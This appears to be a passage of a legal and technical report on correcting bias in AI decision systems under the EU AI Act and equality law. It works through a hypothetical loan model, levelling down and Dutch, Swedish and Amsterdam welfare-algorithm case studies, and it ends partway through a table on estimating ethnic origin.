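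The model may also predict less accurately for a minority because it mostly learned from the majority. In 2023, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, an equality body, considered a related question from the dating app Breeze, which had asked whether it could adjust its algorithm so that dark-skinned and non-Dutch users were recommended as often as others. The Institute said this would not be preferential treatment and that Breeze was obliged to act. The opinion supports the view that correcting a model can count as preventing discrimination, but it is not a court ruling, and it concerns dating recommendations rather than a choice between ranked candidates.

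Even an accurate prediction does not determine a decision. Weerts and colleagues describe clinics that double-book appointments for patients likely to miss them, so groups with more predicted no-shows wait longer. One study found that a schedule designed to shorten the longest-waiting group's wait cost about the same. A bank's score cutoff is also a business choice, so the bank cannot claim that it had to refuse anyone because of their score.

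This argument does not fully answer Poe's objection. In the loan example, the base rates really do differ, so closing the approval gap would require the bank to treat men and women with the same risk differently. Weerts and colleagues agree that demographic parity and equalised odds require such treatment when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. They disagree with Poe mainly about what counts as neutral. Poe treats the most accurate prediction as the fair starting point, while they reject the idea that existing inequality is a neutral baseline.

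The argument that a correction prevents discrimination is convincing when the provider can show a specific fault, such as wrong labels, missing data on women or an input that predicts poorly for them, and the correction targets that fault. The argument is much weaker when the only evidence is a gap between men and women. A provider should therefore investigate the cause before choosing a method, and keep the evidence in case a man who was refused sues.

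Article 10(2)(g) of the AI Act supports the provider's case because it requires measures to prevent and mitigate bias, a general duty that EU equality law does not impose. In Bilka-Kaufhaus (1986), for example, the Court held that an employer did not have to design its pension scheme around women's family responsibilities. But the measures must be appropriate, and the Act does not amend the equality directives, so a bank could hardly defend a measure as appropriate if it breaches Directive 2004/113.

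### Levelling down

A bank can also close the gap by treating men worse. Suppose it randomly refuses one in six of the 468 approved men, which turns away 78 men, 72 of whom would have repaid. The approval rate among men who would repay falls from 90% to 75%, the same as for women. The model now satisfies equal opportunity, although no additional woman gets a loan.

The next table compares this with lowering the women's cutoff to approve 60 more women, 36 of whom would repay. Gaps are in percentage points. The profit figures use the earlier assumption that the bank earns one euro on each repaid loan and loses four on each default.

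| | Present model | Random refusals of men | Lower cutoff for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in approval rates | 27 | 14 | 12 |
| Equal opportunity gap | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Predictive parity gap | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Men refused who would repay | 48 | 120 | 48 |
| Women refused who would repay | 60 | 60 | 24 |
| Change in profit | | −13% | −16% |

Random refusals cost the bank less. They also look better on predictive parity, so a report that listed only gaps could make them seem the better correction.

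Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that common fairness methods encourage this kind of result, though usually in a milder form. These methods select the most accurate model that satisfies an equality condition. Changing the least certain decisions reduces accuracy the least, and both groups contain such decisions. The most accurate solution is therefore often to raise the disadvantaged group's results part of the way and lower the other group's to meet them.

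They ran the introductory example of Fairlearn, an open-source fairness toolkit, on the US census income data, after allowing it to build more complex models. Under each of the three equality conditions they tried, the worse-off group's results improved and the better-off group's declined. They found the same pattern with reweighing in a toolkit from IBM. They concede that these results cannot show whether the better-off group's losses were necessary. A loss counts as levelling down in their sense only if it does nothing to help the other group. If the bank could make only 672 loans in total, refusing men would free money for women, which would be redistribution.

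Serious arguments support equality even when it helps nobody directly. Some philosophers hold that inequality is bad in itself. Levelling down can also remove an advantage that nobody should have had. For example, a bank might automatically approve employees of a few firms whose staff are mostly men, without evidence that they repay more often. Ending this practice would rightly reduce men's approvals. A temporary loss for everyone can also put pressure on those responsible. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe an Oregon county that stopped issuing marriage licences to all couples while the courts decided whether same-sex couples could marry.

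None of this justifies the bank's lottery. A creditworthy man's loan is not an unfair privilege, and the lottery would not improve the model, which would still refuse the same 60 creditworthy women. The lottery would also be direct discrimination, because it would apply only to men. The bank could not call it positive action, because it would give women no advantage.

Although the Act does not mention levelling down, a regulator should therefore not accept random refusals as mitigation under Article 10(2)(g) or as a way to reduce risk under Article 9. Article 10 identifies biases by the harm they are likely to cause. A provider could argue that it identified a gap and removed it, but the harm to women is unchanged and more men now suffer it. To detect such cases, the regulator needs each group's results before and after the correction, not only the size of the gap.

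Mittelstadt and colleagues propose **minimum rate constraints** instead. The developer sets a minimum rate for every group, such as approving at least 90% of those who would repay, and gains nothing by making another group worse off. On the census data, they raised women's rate of favourable predictions to match men's without changing the men's rate. Reaching the same gap between groups this way typically reduces accuracy more than ordinary equality conditions do.

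The proposal has a legal problem in the EU because it adjusts the cutoff separately for each group. It avoids levelling down, but this adjustment makes it among the techniques most open to challenge under Test-Achats. A bank could instead lower the cutoff for everyone until it approved 90% of creditworthy women. More men would also get loans, some of the gap would probably remain and defaults would rise, but the bank would not need to know any applicant's sex to make a decision.

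### Measures that preserve or change inequality

In 2021, Mittelstadt and colleagues introduced the idea of **bias preservation**. Fairness measures that compare error rates, such as equal opportunity and equalised odds, preserve any inequality in the recorded outcomes. Demographic parity is **bias-transforming**, because when base rates differ between groups, even a perfectly accurate model would have to change its decisions to satisfy it.

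The objection to bias-preserving measures is that a model can pass them while reproducing any effects of unequal pay, unpaid care work or past discrimination in the recorded data. A claim of indirect discrimination starts from the unequal outcome, so a bank that tests only error rates could face a claim it did not expect.

A defender of these measures can reply that a lender cannot repair the labour market. To reach parity, the bank might have to lend to people who cannot repay, which would leave them in debt. Poe would add that parity is the equality of results that the Court rejected in Kalanke.

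Supporters of bias-transforming measures can answer that whether a person would repay depends partly on the size of the loan and the repayment schedule. A bank that offered smaller instalments to people returning from a career break might raise women's base rate of repayment and narrow the gap without approving anyone likely to default.

It makes sense for a bank to use both kinds of measure, for different purposes. The gap in approval rates shows where to investigate and is what a claimant would rely on. Error rates help the bank judge a correction once it has checked that its records are sound. Mittelstadt and colleagues also consider equality measures helpful as warnings, and object mainly to using them to decide which model to deploy.

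### Choosing a flattering measure

Because the measures conflict, a provider can usually find one that makes its model look good. Meding calls this "fairness hacking" or "d-hacking". After the random refusals, the bank could report a small gap in predictive parity and no gap in equal opportunity. Both figures would be true, but they wouldn't show that the bank still refuses a quarter of creditworthy women.

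The Act leaves room for this because it doesn't say which measures are appropriate. Deck and colleagues oppose using a single measure for all systems, since hiring and criminal sentencing raise different concerns. They want democratically legitimate institutions to provide guidance. A provider can also correctly reply that it has to choose which measure to use.

A provider that has to choose one target can still report the other results. Article 9(8) requires providers to set their metrics before testing, but this helps less if the developers have already seen how each metric turns out during training. Reporting the underlying counts is a stronger safeguard. These are the numbers of men and women the model approved and refused, and how many in each of these four groups would repay. Anyone with these figures can calculate all the group measures in this section and recognise levelling down.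 The bank should also explain how it estimated repayment among refused applicants.

### Methods, duties and legal risk

The characteristic in the table is sex. For ethnic origin, the provider would also need permission to process the data. The risk ratings are judgements based on the cases above, because the Court has not ruled on most of these methods.

| Method | Duty it can serve | Evidence it produces | Protected data needed | Legal risk |
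|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting sex from the inputs | Avoiding direct discrimination | List of inputs and a test for proxies | Sex of a test sample, to check the effect | Low for direct discrimination; indirect discrimination may remain |
| Correcting labels or collecting better data | Article 10(2)(g) and 10(3) | Checked sample of files, with error rates by sex | Sex of past borrowers | Low |
| Reweighing or oversampling | Article 10(2)(g) | Weights, and results by sex before and after | Sex of past borrowers | Low if it offsets a proven fault; higher if the records are correct |
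| Constrained or adversarial training without sex as an input | Article 9, reducing risk through design | Chosen limit or penalty, and results by sex | Sex of people in the training and test data | Moderate; higher if it overrides real differences in risk |
| Constrained training with sex as an input | Article 9, but only if lawful | As above, plus the effect of sex on scores | Sex of past borrowers and every applicant | High |
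| One lower cutoff for everyone | Article 9, if it meets a minimum rate for each group | Approvals and defaults by sex at each cutoff | Sex of a test sample | Low |
| Separate cutoffs | Article 9, but only if lawful | Both cutoffs, and error rates by sex | Sex of a test sample and every applicant | High under Test-Achats |
| Tie-breaker with individual review | Positive action that national law permits | Width of the tie, and reasons for each decision | Sex of applicants within the tie | High without a national legal basis; moderate with one |
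| Random refusals in the better-off group | None | A smaller gap, with no gain for the other group | Sex of every applicant | Very high |

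## Bias testing in European welfare, hiring and lending

A lawful bias correction can still fail on real applicants. The best European evidence on this comes from welfare offices, because parliaments, courts and journalists have obtained the kind of records from them that banks and employers rarely have to release.

### The Dutch childcare benefits model

The benefits office of the Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit to about 583,000 households. From 2013 it used a model to choose which applications its staff should check. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), explains how the model worked. The office trained it on correct and incorrect applications and kept adding new examples. The model gave each application a score between 0 and 1 from several dozen indicators,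 including the distance between home and childcare centre and whether the applicant was Dutch. Each month, staff checked the 100 applications with the highest scores, but they could not see why the model had picked them. A high score could delay payment and often led to a request for documents.

The authority established that the model used nationality as an indicator from at least March 2016 to October 2018. The office dropped the indicator because retraining showed that it no longer improved the predictions, not because anyone had tested for bias. The authority found the indicator unlawful and discriminatory. A foreign parent's entitlement depended on living lawfully in the Netherlands, which the model did not include. The authority based its finding on the use of nationality, not on a comparison of error rates. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) imposed a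 €2.75 million fine on the finance minister for this and two other breaches involving nationality data.

The model was only part of the wider scandal. According to DutchNews.nl's *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families* (2021), thousands of families lost their benefits between 2004 and 2019 and had to repay what they had received, sometimes because of a missing signature. The cabinet resigned in January 2021. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020) blames rigid laws, action against whole groups of parents and an "all or nothing" approach to repayment. Risk profiles were outside that inquiry's remit, but the House's later inquiry report, *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), covers them. It concludes that officials violated people's rights to privacy and equal treatment in the way they carried out risk-based checks, and that the underlying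 patterns persist.

Under the AI Act, the model would have been high-risk because it helped decide on public benefits. Its technical documentation would have had to describe the inputs, so any authority that requested it would have seen the nationality indicator. Article 14 would have required a design that let staff interpret the score. Article 15(4), on feedback loops, would have applied because the model kept learning.

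But data protection law already prohibited the indicator, and the office used it anyway. In July 2017, the tax authority told the regulator that it did not use nationality to select applicants for extra checks. The head of the benefits office later admitted that this answer was not entirely complete. The Act would not have changed the repayment rules either.

### SyRI and the secret risk model

SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie, let Dutch public bodies combine their files to look for benefit, tax and labour-law fraud. The files could cover work, fines, taxes, property, housing and much else. The model gave points for each risk indicator, with more points for less likely ones, and picked out cases that reached a cutoff. Analysts then decided which people to report for investigation, and nobody had to tell those people they had been reported.

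Several civil society groups and a trade union challenged the system. In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), The Hague District Court held that the legislation violated the right to private life. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a sufficiently important aim, but found the system neither transparent nor verifiable enough.

No one could test SyRI for bias, because the government kept the indicators and the model secret. The government confirmed that it had used SyRI only in "problem districts". The court saw a risk that the system would make links based on low socio-economic status or an immigration background, and could not tell whether the safeguards addressed that risk. The government pointed out that analysts checked for false positives, but the court considered this insufficient because the analysts' method was also secret. The court did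 not find that SyRI had discriminated, and it rejected a request to make the government disclose the risk models.

The AI Act might not apply to a system like SyRI. The court saw no sign that SyRI learned from data, and the government called it a simple decision tree with predetermined indicators. If officials wrote its rules by hand, it would not meet the Act's definition of an AI system, and none of the high-risk duties would have applied.

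If SyRI fell under the Act, the documentation and notice duties would have reduced its secrecy. The duties on training data would not have addressed the decision to search only certain neighbourhoods, because that was a choice about where to use the system. The Article 27 impact assessment is better suited to that problem.

### Sweden's parental benefit model

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency pays parents who take time off work to care for a sick child. It used a model to score applicants and sent those with the highest scores to investigators. The agency has never disclosed the model's inputs. In 2018, its supervisory body concluded that the model did not ensure equal treatment, but the agency rejected the finding.

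Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* describes how journalists later obtained the supervisory body's data and tested the model against six definitions of fairness. The data cover 6,129 people the agency investigated in 2017, of whom the model selected 5,082 and the agency chose 1,047 at random. The random sample makes the audit possible because it shows how often each group makes mistakes, regardless of the model's predictions.

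The table compares each group with its opposite, such as women with men. A figure of 2 means twice as likely.

| Group | Selected by the model | Selected, among people who made no mistake | Mistake found, among people selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | over 1.5 | over 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign background | almost 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| No university degree | over 3.3 | over 3 | 1.19 |
| Income below the median | almost 3 | over 3 | 1.09 |

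The agency could defend its selection of people with a foreign background as Northpointe defended COMPAS, because investigators found mistakes more often among those the model selected. It cannot defend its selection of women this way, because the model selected them more often, those selections were correct less often, and women in the random sample made no more mistakes than men.

The agency later designed its own fairness test. A group fails the first step if its share of the people selected is at least double or at most half its share of the random sample, or differs from it by more than 30 percentage points. If women and men each made up half of the random sample, women could make up 80% of the people selected, four times as many as men, without failing this step. Only groups that fail go on to the second step, which compares their share of the people selected with their share of the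 mistakes found. Lighthouse Reports ran the 2017 data through both steps. Only people with higher education failed the first, because their share had halved, and every group passed the second.

The agency did not dispute the journalists' analysis. It argued that wrongly selecting some groups more often does not disadvantage them, because a human investigator always makes the final decision. The Swedish data protection authority, IMY, opened an investigation in June 2025. The agency replied in September that it had stopped using its machine-learning model for this benefit just over a month earlier, according to IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025). IMY closed the case in November without deciding whether the model had been lawful.

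The audit has limits. The data are from 2017, and the journalists received a separate dataset for each characteristic, so they could not check how the model treated people with a combination of characteristics, such as women with a foreign background.

The AI Act would have required results for specific groups in the technical documentation, so the agency would have had to measure the gaps between them, but it might still have kept the model. Article 9 lets the provider set the thresholds, so the agency could have presented its own test as compliance. A market surveillance authority could object that the thresholds were far too loose, but only if it reviewed the file. A public authority that already uses such a model may also have until August 2030 to comply.

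### Smart Check before its launch

Rotterdam told journalists that it had never run code to check whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and the French welfare agency CNAF said that it had never audited its model for bias. Amsterdam did far more to test for bias, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, which gives the methods and results of an eight-month investigation.

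When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who may ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model meant to take over the first screening and flag fewer people, more accurately. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

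The developers chose a model whose predictions are relatively easy to explain. It used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, and avoided likely proxies such as postcodes. The model flagged anyone who scored above 0.56.

They trained it on 3,400 past investigations, which caused two problems. The city admitted that the label "investigation-worthy" depended partly on its staff's judgement. The past cases were also unrepresentative of the people the model would score, because more than half had this label, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

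The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project, but the Participation Council, whose 15 members represent people on benefits, did not. The council's criticism led the city to drop some inputs, including age, but in March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment. It argued that checking every applicant with an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

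### The city's choice of fairness measure

The city wanted to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly. It therefore compared the **false positive share**, the proportion of everyone in a group whom the model wrongly flags. These are the results for the first model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
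| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

On the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged. But among people who needed no investigation, the difference was 70%. The two results differ because

false positive share = false positive rate × share of the group needing no investigation

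The figures imply that 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants in these data needed no investigation. If the city had made the false positive shares equal, then among applicants who needed no investigation, non-Dutch applicants would still have been about 30% more likely to be flagged than Dutch applicants. The measure therefore understates how often a model wrongly suspects people in a group with many recorded errors. If caseworkers' bias caused some of those records, the measure would have hidden part of the effect of that bias.

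The city rejected the measure in the last row. It reasonably argued that this measure reflects how efficiently the model finds errors rather than the model's overall effect on vulnerable groups.

### Reweighing and the live pilot

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts investigated the flagged cases again, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city also examined its caseworkers' decisions and found bias in the opposite direction.

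The team then reweighed the training data by nationality. Among cases labelled as worth investigating, it gave more weight to those of people with a Western nationality and less to those of people with a non-Western nationality. It did the reverse for the other cases. The team used nationality only in training, not to score new applicants, and did not try to correct any other bias.

The difference by nationality almost disappeared on the earlier applications. In internal tests, the model also appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Before the pilot, the city wrote in the Dutch government's algorithm register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process for almost all sensitive characteristics.

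As a side effect, the reweighing increased the difference in the last row of the table. It also increased the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that the model might still discriminate against particular combinations, such as women with a migration background.

In 2023 the city used the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. This table shows who was more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage:

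| Stage | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, earlier applications | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighed model, earlier applications | About equal | Men, much as before |
| Reweighed model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The model also flagged more people than the city had planned and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. The project manager said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. The team wanted about another year to improve it, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

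Amsterdam then went back to relying on its caseworkers, although its own analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. By the time the Pulitzer Center published its account in June 2025, the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in the process.

### Why the correction failed on new applicants

Lighthouse Reports convincingly attributes the extra investigations to the cutoff of 0.56, which the city could have raised. The cutoff was too low because errors were far more common in the training data than among real applicants.

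The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. A change in the applicants could be part of the reason, because the false positive share depends on how many people in each group need no investigation. A gap can therefore open even if the model's error rates stay the same. But this alone would have turned the gap against Dutch applicants only if correct applications had become more common among them relative to non-Dutch applicants. The relationship between the inputs and errors may also have changed, or investigators may have judged the new cases differently.

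A gap between groups could also be due to chance. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. The women's rate is 22% higher, but the gap is 2.2 percentage points with a margin of error of about 3.1, so it could easily be random. With rates of 20% and 24.4%, the relative difference would be the same, but the gap would be slightly larger than its margin of error. A city should therefore decide before a pilot how many applicants it needs to detect the smallest gap it cares about.

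It is also unclear how well the pilot could compare the model with caseworkers. Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed the same applications, while Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. If it did, nobody knows how caseworkers would have treated the same people. The journalists had to rely on totals that the city calculated for them, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results.

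The pilot is good evidence that a bias test on past applications cannot guarantee fair results later. It tested only one model in one city for a few months, so it does not show that reweighing generally fails or that a fair welfare model is impossible.

Smart Check is also the best available test of the Act's approach, because Amsterdam voluntarily did much of what the Act will require. The city examined its data for bias, tried to correct the bias it found, tested the result and published a register entry. Article 10(3) might have prevented one fault, because training data with so many errors were hardly representative of ordinary applicants. But the reweighed model could probably have met the Act's requirements on bias before launch. Article 9 permits testing in real-world conditions but doesn't require it. Without a pilot, the city would have discovered the reversal only through monitoring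 under Article 72, once the model was in regular use.

### Whether professionals correct a biased recommendation

The Dutch and Swedish governments both argued that human reviewers protected people from the system's mistakes. The AI Act also relies on human oversight, and *Better together*, a legal article on the Act, treats countering AI bias as one purpose of that oversight.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether this works in hiring and lending. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Some received recommendations from a "generic" AI that discriminated, and others from an AI programmed to be fair. The researchers also looked at the choices people made without AI, then held interviews and workshops with some of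 the participants and with experts.

The professionals were equally likely to follow the discriminatory AI and the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The fair AI made their choices less biased by gender but not by nationality. Gaudeul and colleagues also found that participants' own preferences influenced their choices just as much with AI as without it, so a fair recommendation did not stop people from acting on their own biases.

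A simple calculation shows what this could mean for the bank's loan model, which approves 78% of men and 51% of women. Suppose loan officers follow the model in 80% of cases, chosen without regard to sex or to what it recommends. In the remaining cases they decide for themselves, and approve men 10 percentage points more often than women. The final gap is then

0.8 × 27 + 0.2 × 10 = 23.6 percentage points

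The officers narrow the gap slightly because they are less biased than the model, and would widen it if they were more biased. To remove the gap, they would have to recognise which recommendations were unfair, and the participants in the experiment showed no sign of doing so.

Article 14 would require human oversight of a real system of this kind, but that oversight would not reliably catch the fault. A loan officer who sees one applicant at a time has little chance of noticing a pattern across hundreds, so the bank also needs someone to compare the results for men and women, in both the model's recommendations and the final decisions. The Swedish agency's argument that a human makes the final decision is weak for the same reason.

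The experiment used hiring and lending scenarios, not real applications, and covered only two countries. Professionals might be more careful when they are responsible for an actual loan, or less careful when they have hundreds of cases. Evidence from real recruitment is scarce. When Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied gender bias in candidate recommendations at Denmark's largest job portal, they knew of no earlier work that had measured and compared the fairness of human, AI and combined decisions in recruitment.

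## Using sensitive data to find bias, 2024 to 2026

Comparing decisions across groups requires knowing or estimating which group each person belongs to. A bank usually knows its applicants' sex and age. As Ruohonen (2024) notes in *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations*, neither is special category data, so the bank can use both to test its loan model if it has an ordinary legal basis under the GDPR. Testing by ethnic origin is much harder because Article 9 of the GDPR generally forbids processing data that reveal ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation, and banks do not normally record such data.

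*Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2025) gives the example of a government office that pays smaller grants to students who live with their parents. The office uses a model to look for students who falsely claim to have moved out. The model's inputs are each student's age, type of education and distance from their parents' home. These inputs don't include ethnic origin, but any of them, alone or in combination, could be a proxy for it. The office can find out only by comparing the inputs with students' actual ethnic origin. The example comes from a Dutch audit in which the auditors had no data on ethnic origin and tested for bias against other groups instead.

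The GDPR allows the use of sensitive data with a person's explicit consent, but only if they give it freely. Ruohonen points out that data protection regulators do not accept consent in recruitment, because applicants have too little power to refuse. Loan applicants may feel similar pressure. Most of the other exceptions that could allow bias testing depend on a specific EU or national law, and van Bekkum knew of no national law in Europe that allowed the use of sensitive data for this purpose.

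### Article 10(5) of the 2024 Act

Article 10(5) of the AI Act was meant to fill this gap. It let providers of high-risk systems process special category data where this was "strictly necessary" to find and correct bias under Article 10(2)(f) and (g), subject to six conditions.

Van Bekkum interprets "strictly necessary" through the case law of the Court of Justice. In Schecke (2010), the Court found a measure unnecessary because less intrusive measures could have achieved the same aims. A bank would therefore have to decide exactly which bias it was looking for and choose the test that needed the smallest amount of sensitive data. Van Bekkum expects providers to find this difficult, because it is often unclear how a measured bias relates to unlawful discrimination.

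Van Bekkum also identifies gaps in the permission. It covered only providers, who often cannot judge how their systems will affect people elsewhere. A Greek provider that rents a hiring tool to a Dutch employer, for example, may know little about the ethnic groups among the employer's applicants. The permission also covered only training, validation and testing data, so providers could not use it to look for bias caused by the model's design or by how customers used the model. He thinks the legislators chose this limit to stop companies from continuously processing sensitive data to monitor their systems.

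The Dutch equality body had told the dating app Breeze to correct its algorithm. But Article 10(5) would not have let Breeze collect data on users' ethnic origin, because dating apps are not high-risk systems.

### From the proposal to Article 4a

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed replacing Article 10(5) with a new Article 4a. The new article would cover providers and deployers of all AI systems and models, and would lower the standard from "strictly necessary" to "necessary".

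The EDPB and EDPS's *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) followed on 20 January. The EDPB, or European Data Protection Board, brings together the national data protection authorities, and the EDPS, or European Data Protection Supervisor, oversees the EU's own institutions. They supported the extension in principle but asked for several changes, and the legislators adopted most of them:

| | Commission's proposal | Joint opinion | Article 4a as adopted |
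|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for providers of high-risk systems | "necessary" | strict necessity | "strictly necessary" |
| Standard for everyone else | "necessary and proportionate" | strict necessity | "strictly necessary" |
| Biases that everyone else may look for | only a reference to the purposes of paragraph 1 | those in Article 10(2)(f), and for other systems only where the risk is serious enough | those in Article 10(2)(f), with no separate test of seriousness |
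| Duty to test for everyone else | unclear | say clearly whether there is one | none |
| Examples of other systems | none | give some in a recital | tools that score applications for public permits or licences |

The Omnibus deleted Article 10(5) on 27 July 2026, six days before it was due to apply, so no provider could rely on it. The European Parliament and Council set no separate starting date for Article 4a. It is between Articles 4 and 5, whose chapters have applied since February 2025, so it should have applied as soon as the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July. Recital 9 could instead mean that it applied from 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. On either reading, a bank can already use Article 4a for the purpose the recital gives, which is to prepare for the duties that will apply to its loan model from December 2027.

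The grace period in Article 111(2) exempts loan models already in use from the high-risk duties as long as their design stays the same. Read literally, it would also deny their operators the permission in Article 4a. The recital suggests that the legislators did not intend this, but data protection authorities interpret exceptions to the ban narrowly, so a bank that wants to test an old model should ask its authority first.

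### An audit by ethnic origin

Suppose 100 of the bank's 1,000 loan applicants belong to an ethnic minority. The model approves 48 of them (48%) and 624 of the other 900 (69.3%). The bank doesn't know these figures, but it suspects that the model uses postcode as a proxy for ethnic origin. The bank built the model itself and wants to ask the applicants about their ethnic origin.

Condition (a) of Article 4a(1) allows this only if the bank cannot detect and correct the bias effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. The bank has to consider these alternatives before it sends out any questions.

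The bank then has to decide how many applicants to ask, since the GDPR requires it to use as little data as possible. Van Bekkum recommends asking only a sample when that is enough. In this example the bank needs to ask everyone, because even with 100 minority applicants a standard test would often miss a gap of less than about 15 percentage points. A bank with 50,000 applicants, a tenth of them from the minority, could reliably detect a gap of 10 points by asking roughly 2,100 applicants.

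The Court of Justice held in Jyske Finans that no single criterion determines ethnic origin, so the wording of the question matters too. The bank can either let applicants describe their own ethnic origin or classify them by fixed criteria, such as their parents' country of birth, and the two methods may produce different groups. Van Bekkum knows of no best practice but considers both methods compatible with human rights.

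Condition (b) requires technical limits on re-use and up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation. The bank could replace names with codes, store the key separately, and keep the answers in a database that the scoring and marketing software cannot read. To meet condition (c), it could give access to three named analysts who have signed confidentiality agreements, and log every time they open the data. Loan officers should have no access. Under condition (d), the bank may not pass the answers to anyone else or let others see them.

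Condition (e) requires deletion once the bank has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. This complicates measures that depend on repayment. To compare approval rates among people who would repay, the bank would have to keep new applicants' answers for two years to see who defaulted. It could avoid most of the wait by asking past borrowers instead, but their records would not cover the people it refused.

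Under condition (f), the bank's records must explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not do. An entry might read:

> We will use sensitive data to test whether our use of postcode lowers the approval rate of applicants from this minority. We cannot use local population statistics instead, because they describe residents rather than our applicants, or synthetic data, because we have no real sample from which to create it. We will include all 1,000 applicants, because a smaller sample could miss a large gap. We will delete the data once we have corrected any bias, and after six months at the latest.

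The bank can keep the counts after it deletes the individual answers, as long as nobody can identify a person from them. But it cannot use the deleted answers to test its next model, so it would have to ask again. Ruohonen sees a similar problem for companies that keep retraining their models after launch.

The conditions also restrict how the bank can correct the model. The bank could use data on past borrowers' ethnic origin to reweight the training data, and then delete the ethnic data. Using separate cutoffs for each ethnic group would require the bank to know every new applicant's origin for as long as it used the model, which is very hard to reconcile with condition (e).

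### Deployers and other systems

Article 4a(2) extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. They must meet all six conditions and may look only for biases likely to harm health and safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

Under paragraph 2, a bank that bought its loan model can now test the model's decisions on its own applicants. Breeze could use the same paragraph for its dating algorithm. Unlike paragraph 1, paragraph 2 does not refer to the duties on training and testing data, so it seems to allow tests for bias that arises in use. A bank that built its own model is also its deployer, so it could use paragraph 2 for such tests. It still could not keep a permanent file of its customers' ethnic origin, because condition (e) also applies under paragraph 2.

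The legislators added that paragraph 2 creates no obligation to look for bias. Deployers need not use it, but equality law still applies to their decisions. Article 10(2), however, will require providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias.

This difference also matters because the GDPR still requires an ordinary legal basis where Article 4a lifts the ban on processing sensitive data. Van Bekkum considers a legal obligation the most plausible basis for providers, because the Act requires them to examine their data. A deployer acting under paragraph 2 has no such obligation, and neither does the provider of a loan model until December 2027. Without that obligation, a private bank would probably have to rely on its legitimate interest in preventing discrimination. It would then have to inform people and let them object. Van Bekkum warns that if many people object, the data could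 become unrepresentative.

### Synthetic and anonymised data

Condition (a) requires the bank to consider synthetic data before it uses sensitive data, and the GDPR does not apply to synthetic data that nobody can trace to a person. But software can create representative synthetic data only from a sample of real data, and a bank that has never recorded anyone's ethnic origin has no such sample. Van Bekkum concludes that a provider may need the permission to use sensitive data just to create the synthetic data.

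Synthetic data are more useful once a real sample exists. The bank could create artificial records from it, delete the originals and let its developers work on the artificial ones. But the gap in the artificial records may differ from the real one, especially for a minority with few real records to imitate. *Where to Intervene?* found that such differences can disrupt corrections made before or during training. The bank should therefore measure the gap on the real sample before deleting it.

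Published statistics are another kind of anonymised data. A statistics office may publish the share of each ethnic group by postcode, but these figures describe everyone who lives there, and the people who apply for a loan may be quite different. Van Bekkum makes the same objection to using such figures to test the student grant model.

### Estimates and surveys

A bank could estimate ethnic origin from surnames and postcodes, but how well this works depends on the data. In experiments by Ceccon and colleagues, the proxies for ethnicity were very strong in one dataset and weak in others.

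Even a fairly good estimate can give a misleading gap. Suppose the bank's method recognises 70 of the 100 minority applicants and wrongly counts 45 other applicants as minority. The table shows what the bank would find if these errors were unrelated to its decisions, and what it would find if they were related. The last row shows the results of a voluntary survey sent after the decision, which 60% of approved and 20% of refused applicants answer.

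| | Minority approved | Others approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True figures | 48.0% | 69.3% | 21.3 points |
| Estimate, errors unrelated to decisions | 56.3% | 68.6% | 12.3 points |
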